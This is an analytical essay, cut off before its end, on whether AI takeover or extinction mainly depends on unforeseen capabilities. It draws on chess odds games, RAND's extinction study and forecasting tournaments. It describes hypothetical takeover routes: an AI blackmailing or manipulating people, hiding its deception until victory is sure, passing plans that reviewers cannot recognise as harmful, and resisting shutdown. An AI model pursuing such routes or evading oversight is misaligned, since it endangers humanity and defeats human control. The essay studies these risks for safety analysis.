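# Unknown Unknowns as the Main Route to AI Catastrophe: Mental Exploits, Computing Speedups and Nanotechnology

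## What the argument claims and the terms it uses

The argument from unknown unknowns concerns how artificial intelligence (AI) could destroy humanity. Writers on AI risk have described many attacks that a hostile AI might attempt, such as engineering a pandemic or sabotaging power grids. People could probably survive a good number of these, because a pandemic misses some people, engineers can rebuild a grid, and a campaign that runs for months leaves time to notice and respond. Those who make the argument accept much of this. They conclude that if the attacks people can describe tend to leave survivors or time to respond, then attacks that leave no survivors depend mainly on abilities that nobody can list in advance.

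The argument is hard to support directly because nobody can give an example of a capability that nobody has thought of. Its supporters instead cite past surprises in science and use a few extreme technologies as placeholders for the unknown capabilities. Much of the dispute is about how strong this indirect evidence is.

### The basic terms

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task, including science and strategy. "Intelligence" here covers any trait that goes into making effective decisions, as it does in AISafety.info's introductory article on AI risk, *AI can win a conflict against us*.

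A takeover is an AI or group of AIs gaining lasting control against human wishes, whether or not people die. According to AISafety.info, the chance that an AI attempts one depends on its strength relative to humanity. A weak AI might obey, one about as strong as humanity might bargain, and a sufficiently capable one might try to seize control. The definition excludes a person or government using a superintelligence they control to rule everyone else. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper on the problems that very rapid AI progress would bring, lists that risk separately as human takeover.

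A survivable scenario is a takeover attempt after which enough people remain alive and free to recover. An unsurvivable one leaves nobody, or nobody able to recover. The death toll alone doesn't determine whether a scenario is survivable. A plague that killed nine people in ten would count as survivable if the remaining tenth shut the AI down and could rebuild, whereas a bloodless takeover that nobody could ever reverse would not.

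A foreseen route is a path to catastrophe that people have already described and could in principle prepare for. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies AI risk, describe several in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), they suggest that an AI might start by paying people to act for it, or by stealing secrets and blackmailing them. It might also break into the systems that control critical infrastructure, and later control machinery and robots directly. A foreseen route could still lead to catastrophe, because people may fail to prepare for it or their preparations may not be enough.

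An unforeseen capability is an ability that nobody has thought of, or one that nobody would expect to work even if they were told the plan. The second case can arise when a plan depends on facts about nature that the people reading it don't know. Writers on the subject call an agent with such plans "strongly uncontainable".

"Unknown unknown" is another name for an unforeseen capability, one that people don't know to ask about. A known unknown is a question people can ask but can't yet answer, such as how quickly an AI with its own laboratory could design a new pathogen. Biologists can argue about that, run partial tests and estimate a range. In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, a page of the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares write that a scientist in 1850 would have had a very hard time guessing many of the inventions of the next hundred years. A general in 1850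 could have asked how far artillery would reach by 1900, but not how to shelter a city from radioactive fallout, because nobody discovered radioactivity until 1896.

Yudkowsky and Soares add that the scientist would not have been helpless, because people have worked out some inventions long before anyone could build them. Their main example is the computer, whose theory Charles Babbage, Ada Lovelace and later Alan Turing helped develop before the machines existed. So the line between the two sorts of ignorance moves over time, sometimes because of careful thought.

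### Extinction and permanent loss of control

Either of these two outcomes can happen without the other, but much writing on AI risk conflates them, and the word "catastrophe" makes that easy. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 435*, describes *Control Inversion*, a paper by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that campaigns on risks from advanced technology. Aguirre argues that increasingly capable AI systems will absorb power from people, whereas ordinary tools give people power. As Clark reads him, humanity could avoid being killed outright and still disempower itself.

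An argument about human extinction may not apply to loss of human control, and vice versa. The claim that remote communities would escape a pandemic is a fair reason to doubt that a pandemic alone would kill everyone. But it does little to show that humanity would keep control, since the staff of an Antarctic station could outlive everyone else and have no means of taking the world back from an AI. Similarly, if governments and companies hand over one decision after another until they can no longer take any of them back, human control has ended, but that doesn't explain why anybody would die.

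The gradual loss of power that worries Aguirre is a problem for the broadest form of the argument from unknown unknowns. People have already described this route, and if the loss were permanent it would be unsurvivable, because nobody would be able to recover. The claim that unsurvivable cases depend on unlisted abilities is therefore easier to defend, at least on its face, for extinction than for loss of control.

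### Three stand-ins for the unforeseen

Nobody can name an unforeseen capability, so people who want to discuss one tend to use extreme examples that already have names. Three examples recur: mental exploits, computing speedups and nanotechnology.

A mental exploit is an input, such as a conversation or an image, that reliably puts a person into a chosen state by some means other than reasons the person would accept on reflection. An AI that had one could make the people guarding it help it without having to convince them by argument.

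A computing speedup is a large gain in useful computation per second or per joule, from better hardware or better algorithms. It could let an AI do years of thinking in days, or run many more copies of itself on the machines it already has.

In this debate, nanotechnology mostly means molecular manufacturing, the proposed use of molecular machines to build products with atomic precision, including copies of the machines. An AI with such machines would no longer depend on human factories and could multiply its equipment as fast as the machines could copy themselves.

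Mental exploits, computing speedups and nanotechnology have all been named and described, so strictly speaking none of them is an unknown unknown. They are stand-ins that illustrate how large an advantage might come from an area that few people are watching. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* includes bioweapons, drone swarms and nanotechnology in its list of destructive technologies, with a separate entry for technologies that nobody has yet concretely anticipated.

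A comment under *Stuxnet, not Skynet*, a post about AI disempowering humanity, suggests a way to read these examples. The commenter separates forecasting from exploratory engineering, which means working out what a device could do if certain assumptions held. A collection of such sketches can inform a forecaster's guesses even if almost nobody expects the assumptions of any given sketch to come true. On that reading, showing that one example is impossible removes an illustration. It should also make the general claim less credible, though how much less is hard to say.

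### How the argument developed

An early version of the dispute appeared on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, at the start of the 2010s. One participant asked whether an AI without nanotechnology was much worse than other disasters. He suggested that if it had to rely on cyberwarfare, tougher infrastructure might protect people from both it and solar storms. His opponent objected that going through an AI's possible techniques one at a time was like securing a computer system by patching holes as they turn up. He asked readers to imagine that Eric Drexler, the engineer who developed the idea of molecular manufacturing, had died in a road accident before he thought of it. Analysts might then examine cyberwarfare, observe that humans can wage it too, and conclude that AI posed no great threat, without ever considering nanotechnology.

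The sceptic answered that appeals to unknown unknowns need some limit, because without one a person could use them to defend a fear of alien invasion or dismiss any evidence at all. His opponent conceded that if nobody could find a single case in which greater intelligence helped an attacker, that would count against the danger. But the cases under discussion were technological arms races, where he thought intelligence plainly did help. His concession seems right, because it means that evidence about foreseen routes has some bearing on unforeseen ones.

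Arbital, a website of explanatory articles, gave the idea a technical vocabulary in July 2015. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, defined an agent as uncontainable in a domain when people can't hold all of its possible strategies in their minds or make sharp predictions about what it can and can't do. His example was a strong chess program playing a novice. The program is uncontainable on the board because it will find moves the novice can't imagine, but it is easy to contain in the wider world because the novice knows it won't reach out and knock the board over. Uncontainability is thus relative to a domain, which people overlook when they say a superintelligence could do anything. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties*, a list of the features that make an AI potentially dangerous, has separate entries for uncontainability and for material capabilities such as molecular nanotechnology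 and a strong mastery of biology.

Yudkowsky and Soares brought the argument to a general readership in a 2025 book. According to *Resources for Chapter 6* in the book's supplement, the sixth chapter, "We'd Lose", addresses the objection that they are imagining impossible technology, since even a superintelligence can't break the laws of physics. Chess is again the main comparison. In *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, also in the supplement, they point out that a person playing against the chess program Stockfish 17 can't predict its moves but can easily predict that it will win. According to AI Frontiers, they call the details of a conflict with AI a "hard call" and the result an "easy call" in the book.

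The chess comparison has two limits. Chess begins with equal forces, and a master who gives up enough pieces at the start will lose to an ordinary player, so confidence that the AI would win depends on the resources it has. The comparison also concerns only who wins. A player can win with most of the opponent's pieces still on the board, so even a good prediction that an AI would take over doesn't imply that humans would go extinct.

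While drafting the book in 2024, Yudkowsky wrote a dialogue in the form of a quiz show, which he left out of the book and later posted online. Two contestants guess whether a superintelligence could perform various feats that sound impossible, and the host then reveals that human researchers, or in one case ordinary living cells, have already managed several of them. Yudkowsky uses these examples to argue against calling something impossible because one can't immediately see how to do it. But the examples are surprises that have since been explained, and they don't show how often a feat that sounds impossible really is impossible.

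### Three positions

Some people think unforeseen AI capabilities are what would kill everyone, because humanity could resist or outlast the attacks it can describe.

Others hold that an AI could defeat humanity by routes people already foresee and understand, without needing exotic technology. Holden Karnofsky leans this way in *AI could defeat all of us combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes. He labels as "standard" the argument that an AI would win through what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls cognitive superpowers, which include hacking software across the world and manipulating human psychology, and he looks for a case that requires less. Another comment under *Stuxnet, not Skynet* argues that the conquistadors did nothing magical to defeat the Aztecs. But steel and horses, though ordinary to the Spaniards, were new to the Aztecs, who could hardly have prepared for them. The conquest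 is also a poor precedent for extinction, though it is one for losing control, because descendants of the Aztecs are alive today.

Yudkowsky and Soares don't fit neatly into either camp, because they expect a superintelligence to gain an overwhelming advantage but don't think their argument needs it. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that a superintelligence would most likely find some technology at least as powerful as nanotechnology, after which "humanity just loses". They add that this guess isn't critical to their argument, because they expect humanity to lose even in a world with no such technology. The book's takeover story doesn't use general-purpose atomically precise manufacturing, and a critic who refuted nanotechnology would still have to answer most of the book.

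The remaining position is that the appeal to the unknown is empty, because people can use it to support any fear and no evidence could count against it. Someone can hold this view without thinking that AI is safe. They may only want the case for danger to rest on things other people can check.

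## Capabilities that people cannot foresee

A plan can surprise people because they overlooked it, because there were too many plans for them to consider, or because it relies on facts they don't know. Different defences work against each kind of surprise. The argument from unknown unknowns is strongest when people lack the facts, since thinking harder would not have helped them foresee the plan.

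### Three grades of surprise

An overlooked move is an option that people didn't think of but would recognise as good if they saw it. Chess programs produce many of these. According to Quanta Magazine (2018), experts marvelled at the aggressive, unfamiliar style of AlphaZero, which taught itself the game, and the Danish grandmaster Peter Heine Nielsen compared it to a superior species showing people how it played chess. Strong players could still study the games afterwards and see why many of the moves worked.

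An agent is cognitively uncontainable when it has more possible strategies than people can hold in mind. Tic-tac-toe is too small for this. Each of its nine squares is empty or holds a nought or a cross, so there are at most 3^9, or 19,683, arrangements. People can learn to play it perfectly, and Yudkowsky points out that even a perfect opponent can then only draw with them. Chess has about 10^43 positions and Go about 10^170, but Irpan (2016) objects to measuring difficulty by the number of positions. The game of Nim supports his objection. Players take turns removing counters from heaps of any size, yet a short rule gives the right move in every winnable position.

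Strong uncontainability also requires the agent to use facts that people don't know. Arbital gives the example of a person from the tenth or eleventh century (versions differ) who is asked how people a thousand years later might cool a house. The person would understand the problem and might offer sensible answers, such as building somewhere cooler or running stream water through the living room, but would not suggest an air conditioner. Even with an exact blueprint, they would have no reason to expect the device to cool anything, because they wouldn't know how pressure affects the temperature of a gas or that electricity can drive a compressor.

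A chess beginner who watches a grandmaster sacrifice a queen may think it is a blunder, much as the medieval householder would dismiss the blueprint. But the beginner already knows every rule that makes the sacrifice work, so someone could explain it by showing them the rest of the game move by move, whereas the householder would first need to learn some physics. On Arbital's definition, a chess program is therefore cognitively uncontainable for a human opponent but not strongly uncontainable.

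People might try to control an AI by reading its plans before it acts. A competent reviewer would probably catch a harmful plan that they simply hadn't thought of, because they would see the harm once they read it. But they might approve a harmful plan that relied on facts they didn't know, just as a medieval inspector might pass an air conditioner as a harmless metal box.

### Rich domains

Some practical problems may be more like chess and others more like cooling a house. The reference entry *Rich domain* calls a domain rich, relative to human intelligence, to the extent that its space of strategies is too large and irregular for people to find all the best ones, and its known rules don't let people easily prove that some event can't happen.

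Chess on the board meets only the size condition. Anyone who knows the rules can prove that a bishop that starts on a white square will never capture a piece on a black one, however brilliant the player. In *Logical game*, Yudkowsky describes "logical chess", an imaginary version in which the universe contains only the board and two players, and the rules are laws of physics. In real-world chess, a player can also bribe or drug the opponent, or rearrange the board when they aren't looking. Of the two, he counts only real-world chess as rich.

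Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* extends the claim to nearly every practical problem, because most things in the world are connected to many others. Most practical problems may well be rich, but this supports strong uncontainability less than it seems to. People already understand bribery, so that example shows only that a real game offers more moves than the rulebook lists. A physical connection is also useless to an agent that can't control its effects. Arbital's own example is a pebble thrown on Earth, which pulls very slightly on the Moon, presumably in no way that an AI could exploit.

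### Predicting the winner without the moves

The chess comparison in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* depends on people being able to foresee a result without foreseeing how it comes about. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* names this state after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. When Vinge tried to write a story about the first human with amplified intelligence, the editor John Campbell replied that neither he nor anyone else could write it. To work out exactly what a much cleverer character would do, an author would have to be that clever. With a sufficiently intelligent agent, people become less confident about its exact actions and more confident about the final outcome.

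Arbital uses a thought experiment about Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov, to explain how an observer can be confident about who will win without being able to predict the moves. Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and the observer gives each a probability of 5 per cent. A second player, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random according to the observer's own probabilities. The observer has the same expectations about both players' next move in any position, yet expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. If Deep Blue makes a move the observer thought unlikely, the observer should suspect that the move is good, whereas the same move from RandomBlue is probably bad.

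There is no contradiction, because the observer can't trace every line of play that follows from each position. They know that Deep Blue chooses moves for their effect on winning, and their move-by-move probabilities don't capture that knowledge. The reasoning fails in very simple, closed domains such as tic-tac-toe, where people already know the best play and a stronger player can't improve on it.

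The Elo system, which chess organisations use to rate players, puts a number on confidence about results. If a player has a rating D points above the opponent's, the player's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5. For D = 800, the power of ten is 10^(−2), or 0.01, so E is 1/1.01, or about 0.99. The stronger player should collect about 99 points from 100 games, and nothing in the calculation refers to a single move. For an example with a smaller gap, Lichess' *GM Andrew Tang defends humanity against Leela Chess Zero* describes a match in which a grandmaster took 4 points out of 44 from an early version of the program Leela. That is one point in eleven, exactly what the formula gives for a player 400 points weaker.

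*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) offers a proof that people can't precisely and consistently predict a superintelligence's actions, even if they know its ultimate goals. If a person could accurately predict its decisions, they could make the same decisions themselves, which would make them as intelligent as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person, so no person can predict its decisions this way.

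The proof shows, at most, that people cannot predict every decision. A weak chess player can often foresee that a master will recapture a piece. Yampolskiy accepts that people can do better than chance, and that they can often predict the overall result without predicting the steps. He cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld, who found that some physical processes can be predicted at a coarser level even though nobody can predict their details without working through every step. He also quotes Michael Nielsen's suggestion that people could use the laws of physics to exclude some futures.

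The proof also does not show that the unpredicted actions would be powerful, or that they would work through unknown facts. Yudkowsky notes that an AI that is less competent than a human overall can still surprise people if it searches options they find hard to handle. In his view, most anecdotes about AI systems doing surprising things fit this description. Yampolskiy's conclusion that unpredictability makes completely safe AI impossible forever therefore seems too strong. In some domains people can limit every possible outcome without predicting the actions, as they can with the bishop. It is unclear whether they could do so for a superintelligence in the real world.

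### Chess with unequal forces

People hold nearly all the factories, armies and power stations, so humanity and an AI would start a conflict with unequal forces. The closest equivalent in chess is a game at odds, in which the more skilled player gives up a piece before the first move.

titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, describes playing such games against Stockfish 14. The blogger, an amateur with an estimated rating of about 1100, would have about 1 chance in 1.3 million of winning an even game by the Elo formula, though titotal calls the formula crude for gaps this large. With Stockfish missing its queen, titotal won nine games out of ten. Two missing bishops made the games roughly even. A missing rook was much less help, and the first win took about fifty games.

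The winning method was to trade pieces. On the usual scale, where a queen is worth 9 points and a pawn 1, the human starts with 39 points to the program's 30, a lead of 30 per cent. After both sides have traded all their bishops and knights, the score is 27 to 18, a lead of 50 per cent, and the program has fewer pieces to set traps with. titotal concludes that some imbalance of resources will always be too large for intelligence to overcome.

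The post *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* reaches a similar conclusion by calculation. It estimates that losing its queen would reduce AlphaZero from about 3500 Elo to about 1500, so a grandmaster rated 2500 should reliably crush it. Later results suggest that 1500 is far too low, at least for fast games. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), by December 2025 a human needed to be nearly as strong as an International Master (rated around 2400) to break even in blitz (games of a few minutes a side) against a version of Leela without its queen.

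Much of the difference comes from how the programs play. Developers trained networks specifically for odds games, partly against other networks that imitate human players, and the resulting programs avoid the exchanges that titotal relied on. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who helps run them, explains that it is better to be behind by 9 to 8 than by 5 to 4. Sadler, also a grandmaster, says that finding the best move matters much less in these games than keeping up the tension, even if that means losing a few more pawns. Titotal's nine wins out of ten are therefore good evidence about Stockfish but much weaker evidence about how much skill can achieve at queen odds.

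The results below come from Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025), the Jerusalem report, and Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026). The last row covers games in which Leela started without its queen and the human started without a knight.

| Human opponents | Leela's handicap | Time for each player | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hikaru Nakamura | Queen | Bullet (about a minute) | Drawn match |
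| Hikaru Nakamura | Knight | Blitz | Leela won 14–2 |
| Hikaru Nakamura | Rook | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Leela won 9.5–4.5 |
| Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | Rook | Mostly 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Leela won 39, drew 11, lost 9 |
| Club players and masters in Jerusalem | Rook | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | Leela won 18, drew 8, lost 5 |
| Jeffery Xiong | Queen for knight | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | Xiong won 20–14 |

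In Jerusalem, Leela scored 22 points out of 31, or 71 per cent. By the Elo formula, that is a lead of about 155 points over opponents with an average rating of 2166, so Leela without a rook performed like an ordinary player rated 2321. It played at blitz speed on a home computer, with up to a dozen games running at once. Every human who beat it at rook odds had an accuracy of at least 97 per cent by Stockfish's measure, and some humans lost despite an accuracy above 90 per cent.

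But Leela did far better when its opponents had less time to think. The same calculation gives it a performance rating of 2909 against the top grandmasters in blitz, nearly 600 points higher than in the slow games. The comparison is rough because the Jerusalem players were much weaker, and many were teenagers whose ratings may have lagged behind their strength. Even so, Leela Chess Zero estimates that at the slow speed a player rated about 2400 would have an even match at rook odds. The best grandmasters are rated several hundred points higher and should win comfortably. If anything similar holds outside chess, an attack that gives people months to respond is much less dangerous than one that gives them minutes, even if the attacker is equally capable.

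Some of the figures may overstate the program's strength. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* analyses public games at many handicaps and suggests that people move on to harder odds once they start winning but carry on if they keep losing, and that humans play worse because they copy the program's speed. The Xiong match has the opposite bias, since he was the only one of several grandmasters and many International Masters to finish ahead in a contest with over 400 games at that speed. Large enough handicaps do eventually let inexperienced players win. A commenter who had played about fifteen ordinary games of chess beat Leela after several attempts when it started without both bishops and both knights, and attributed the win to how few options it had left.

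None of this shows how a handicap in chess, such as a missing rook, would translate into a military one. titotal points out that real conflicts involve secrets, new technology and betrayal, all of which favour the more intelligent side, but also that humanity's initial advantage could be far greater than an extra queen. One reader replied that a superintelligence wouldn't reveal itself until it had made sure of winning. That is plausible for an AI that can wait, though it assumes the AI is already good enough at deception to avoid early detection. Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, reject the idea of an AI taking over by playing "3-dimensional chess".

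The odds games weaken the claim that the winner is always easy to predict. It is easy when both sides start with equal pieces, but experienced people were badly wrong about games with unequal pieces, even though the game has fixed rules and has been studied for centuries. They underestimated the program, which gives some support to those who fear AI. But measuring the effect took over a million games, and nobody could collect comparable data about a takeover.

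### Arguments for and against strong uncontainability

Chess has no hidden rules, so it can't show whether an AI would find strategies that depend on facts people don't know. Arbital offers two general arguments that it would, and Yampolskiy quotes both with approval. One is that some domains are rich and only partly understood. Human psychology is the main example, because it has many unknown pathways and past discoveries about it have often been surprising.

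The other argument generalises from history. People in the tenth century could not have anticipated what people in the twentieth could do, even though their brains were much the same. Every generation so far has lacked important facts about nature, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if ours were the first to have them all.

The historical argument makes a persuasive case that unknown facts exist, but a weaker one about AI. If people's brains hardly changed between the tenth century and the twentieth, greater intelligence can't explain the gap in knowledge, which came from centuries of experiments, instruments and records. A superintelligence would be strongly uncontainable only if it could also acquire facts that humans lack, by running its own experiments or by inferring from existing data what people have missed. It might do either much faster than people, but the air conditioner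 example doesn't show how much faster.

The main counterargument is that people understand some domains very well. Chemists know the rules of their subject precisely and how those rules follow from the underlying physics, so they can be confident that no agent, however intelligent, will turn lead into gold by mixing ordinary chemicals. Arbital also lists a weaker argument from the absence of visible aliens, which applies mostly to questions such as faster-than-light travel.

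The example of turning lead into gold rules out only one method. Somebody in 1850 who concluded that nobody could ever make gold from another element would have been wrong, because nuclear reactions can do it. Limits are most useful when they apply to every way of reaching a result, as conservation of energy does. Both sides can therefore be right about different domains. For example, an agent could be strongly uncontainable in psychology and fully predictable at tic-tac-toe.

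### Feats that sounded impossible

Yudkowsky's fictional quiz show approaches the same question through examples. Several of its questions are about computer security, where human researchers have already extracted information from machines, or bypassed their protections, in ways that most people would have thought impossible. A reader who agreed with the sceptical contestant has made the same mistake. Yudkowsky's answer to the question about travelling faster than light is no, so he isn't claiming that everything is possible.

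The examples are a biased sample of ideas that sound impossible. Yudkowsky chose most of them because they had worked, and the researchers presumably published them for the same reason. This kind of selection tends to leave out failures, such as attacks that security researchers tried and abandoned, or the many designs for perpetual-motion machines. Without knowing how many ideas failed, a reader can't tell whether one in two impossible-sounding feats turns out to be feasible, or one in ten thousand. A fairer test would list the feats before anyone had attempted them and count the successes years later.

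Computer security may also be unusually prone to surprises. Attackers can often try an idea with little effort and repeat it thousands of times, and a protection may fail because its designers ignored one physical detail of the machine. A plan that depends on growing cells or building factories gets slower feedback and can go wrong at more points.

This selection matters for any claim about how often a superintelligence would find feats that sound impossible but are possible. It doesn't affect the conclusion that such feats exist, since one genuine case is enough to establish that. The quiz show's supporters can reasonably reply that an attacker needs only one idea to work and can discard the rest. A low success rate could still be dangerous if the AI could search widely and test its ideas without anyone noticing the failures.

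### What the named examples can show

People use mental exploits, computing speedups and nanotechnology as stand-ins for unforeseen capabilities in two ways that are easy to confuse. One is as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do. In his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky calls his nanotechnology scenario a "lower-bound model" of how a sufficiently powerful intelligence would kill everyone. He uses nanotechnology because he thinks people have analysed it closely enough to show what is physically attainable. A superintelligence might do something else entirely, but in his view it could do at least that much.

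A lower bound needs evidence. Suppose someone glimpses banknotes through a gap in a locked safe and concludes that it holds at least a thousand pounds. If the notes turn out to be play money, the safe might still hold a fortune, but the glimpse is no longer a reason to think so. Similarly, a proof that atomically precise machines can't work would leave open whether a superintelligence has some other decisive advantage, but it would remove one reason to believe that it does.

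Other people use the examples only as illustrations, which don't have to be feasible but also aren't evidence of danger. The thought experiment about Drexler dying before he conceived of molecular manufacturing blurs the two uses. It seems to show that analysts who had never heard of nanotechnology would have missed a great threat, which is true only if nanotechnology is feasible.

The general claim that some decisive capability exists doesn't depend on any one of the three examples, so refuting one doesn't refute the claim. Confirming an example doesn't establish the general claim either. If researchers showed that an AI could build self-copying machines from raw materials, that would be a strong reason to fear AI, but nanotechnology would then be a foreseen route, and people could study the machines, restrict the equipment and plan a defence. The discovery would support the view that foreseen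 routes are enough for catastrophe at least as much as the view that the danger lies in what nobody has imagined.

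## Do the least survivable scenarios need unforeseen capabilities?

Even if there is a decisive capability that nobody has thought of, the attacks people already know about could still make up most of the danger. The argument from unknown unknowns therefore has to compare the two. In steps, it goes like this:

1. Foreseen routes usually leave survivors who could recover, or people can resist them.
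2. There are decisive capabilities that nobody has conceived.
3. An AI could find one and use it before anyone stopped it.
4. So most of the probability of an unsurvivable outcome comes from unforeseen capabilities.

### Shares and totals

The conclusion is about what share of the risk comes from unforeseen capabilities, and it implies little about how large the risk is. Suppose one person thinks there is a 1 per cent chance of an unsurvivable outcome by a foreseen route and a 4 per cent chance of one through an unforeseen capability. Ignoring any overlap, the total is 5 per cent and the unforeseen share is 80 per cent. Another person agrees about the 4 per cent but puts foreseen routes at 6 per cent, so the total is 10 per cent and the unforeseen share is 40 per cent. The second person thinks the total risk is twice as high but should reject the conclusion, because they attribute most of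 that risk to foreseen routes.

The unforeseen share of the risk can also rise while the world gets safer. If better defences against pandemics and cyberattacks cut the foreseen risk from 6 per cent to 1 per cent, and the unforeseen risk stayed at 4 per cent, the unforeseen share would double from 40 to 80 per cent even though the total risk had halved.

The first three premises don't guarantee the conclusion, because they leave out how likely each sort of attack is. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that an AI attacks by a foreseen route, and one such attack in ten would be unsurvivable, so the chance of an unsurvivable foreseen attack is 3 per cent. Suppose there is also a 2 per cent chance that an AI uses an unforeseen capability against humanity, and nine such attacks in ten would be unsurvivable, which adds 1.8 per cent. Foreseen attacks usually leave survivors in this example, as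 premise 1 requires, but unforeseen capabilities account for only 1.8/4.8, or 37.5 per cent, of the unsurvivable risk. This pattern is plausible, because many more AIs might be able to attempt a familiar attack than to discover a new one. All these numbers are invented, and it is hard to know how anyone could estimate the real unforeseen share.

### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

Most routes in public debate use familiar means. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes people using AI to make biological or chemical weapons, and rogue systems that copy themselves, resist shutdown and attack infrastructure. Premise 1 is about what attacks like these could achieve.

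RAND, an American research organisation, tested that claim in a May 2025 report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, who led the research, describes the work in a Scientific American article, *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and spread out. They then looked for a scenario that would prove them wrong. They counted only the death of the entire species, and asked whether an AI could cause this, leaving aside whether it would try.

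The team examined nuclear war, pathogens and deliberate changes to the climate. They found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if it launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, they expected some people to survive and possibly rebuild.

The team found pathogens harder to dismiss. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The team thought an attack with almost total lethality was probably possible, but the AI would then have to reach communities that had cut themselves off. They couldn't determine whether extinction was likely in this scenario and didn't rule it out.

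Ordinary global warming would not be enough either, because people could move towards the poles. But certain industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and releasing enough of them could leave nowhere on Earth habitable. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, which quotes the report at length, RAND's researchers called this "a true extinction threat" that might falsify their hypothesis, though they were unsure what an AI would contribute to it.

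These findings support premise 1 less than the study's sceptical reputation suggests. Of three foreseen threats, the team dismissed one, left one open and accepted that the third could kill everyone. They are sceptical mostly because the plans would be hard to carry out. Vermeer writes that an AI would need to have extinction as its objective, control the relevant physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep running once people were gone. He thinks an AI that lacked any one of these would fail, but that somebody could plausibly build one with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

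Considering the threats one at a time may also make them look more survivable than they are. The Sociable reports that RAND's researchers accept that a capable attacker might combine several methods, and that the survivors of one disaster would be more vulnerable to the next. Eight hundred thousand scattered survivors might be enough to revive the species, but they would struggle to withstand a second attack.

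In *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on these risks, criticises RAND for giving no reason why an advanced AI should limit itself to three methods selected by humans. A reader replied that a critic should first offer a counterexample, meaning another strategy that an AI could use. That is a fair request in most arguments, but someone who believes in unforeseen capabilities can't meet it. RAND asked which scenarios anyone could describe, so even a perfect version of its study could only support or weaken premise 1, not test premise 2.

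Vermeer would not accept the argument from unknown unknowns for that reason. In *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), he calls predictions of extinction "prophecies" because each depends on untestable assumptions about how events would lead to everyone's death. His criticism seems stronger against unforeseen capabilities than against pathogens, which biologists can at least study.

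### Surrender without mass death

The Existential Risk Observatory thinks the main mistake in RAND's study was to count only extinction. Conquerors seldom kill everybody in the territory they want. The Observatory cites the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed 1,150 people and was followed by the surrender of a country of 9 million. On this view, an AI would need only to show enough strength to make resistance look hopeless. Once it had lasting control, it could cause extinction at any later time and by any means.

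The example shows that a population can lose control of its country with very few deaths, but not that the loss would be permanent. The occupation of the Netherlands ended in 1945 because armies from elsewhere defeated Germany, so it was survivable by the definition used here. A worldwide takeover would be more dangerous because no outside power would be left to intervene. It would also be harder to achieve, since the AI would have to subdue every country that could fight back. Even so, premise 1 is much weaker for loss of control than for extinction.

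### Forecasters on the difficulty of killing everyone

A larger group considered the same problem in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. According to Hadshar, who wrote up the forecasters' arguments with the institute, the 169 participants were 80 superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting events, and 89 experts. The tournament defined extinction as a fall in the world's population to below 5,000.

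Some participants thought killing everyone would be extremely difficult logistically. They also argued that millions of people live in very remote places, and that an AI would have little reason to make the great effort needed to find and kill them.

The median forecasts fit these arguments. *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* reports that the median expert gave a 12 per cent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe, meaning the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, and a 3 per cent chance that it would cause extinction. The superforecasters' medians were 2 per cent and 0.4 per cent. Dividing one median by another is crude, but it suggests that both groups expected only about one AI catastrophe in four or five to end in extinction.

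Even so, participants gave AI a higher chance of causing literal extinction than any other threat. *The Extinction Tournament*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, suggests this may be because an AI could deliberately hunt down survivors. A disease might never reach an isolated tribe in the Amazon, but isolation wouldn't protect the tribe from an AI with aircraft and plenty of time. If so, the tribe would be safe only if the AI had no reason to pursue it, which would depend on the AI's aims and how much effort the pursuit would take. Cheap robots could reduce that effort without any unforeseen capability.

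The institute later brought people who worry about AI together with sceptics to find out why they disagree. Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* says that two of the main causes were different views on whether killing all living humans would remain difficult for an advanced AI, and on how long AI will take to far exceed humans in every relevant domain. The groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The median sceptic gave a 30 per cent chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low human well-being, and the median worried participant gave 40 per cent. That category is broader than extinction, so the figures don't show that sceptics expect everyone to die, but they do suggest that some of the confidence behind premise 1 is about the coming decades.

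### Why an AI might need people

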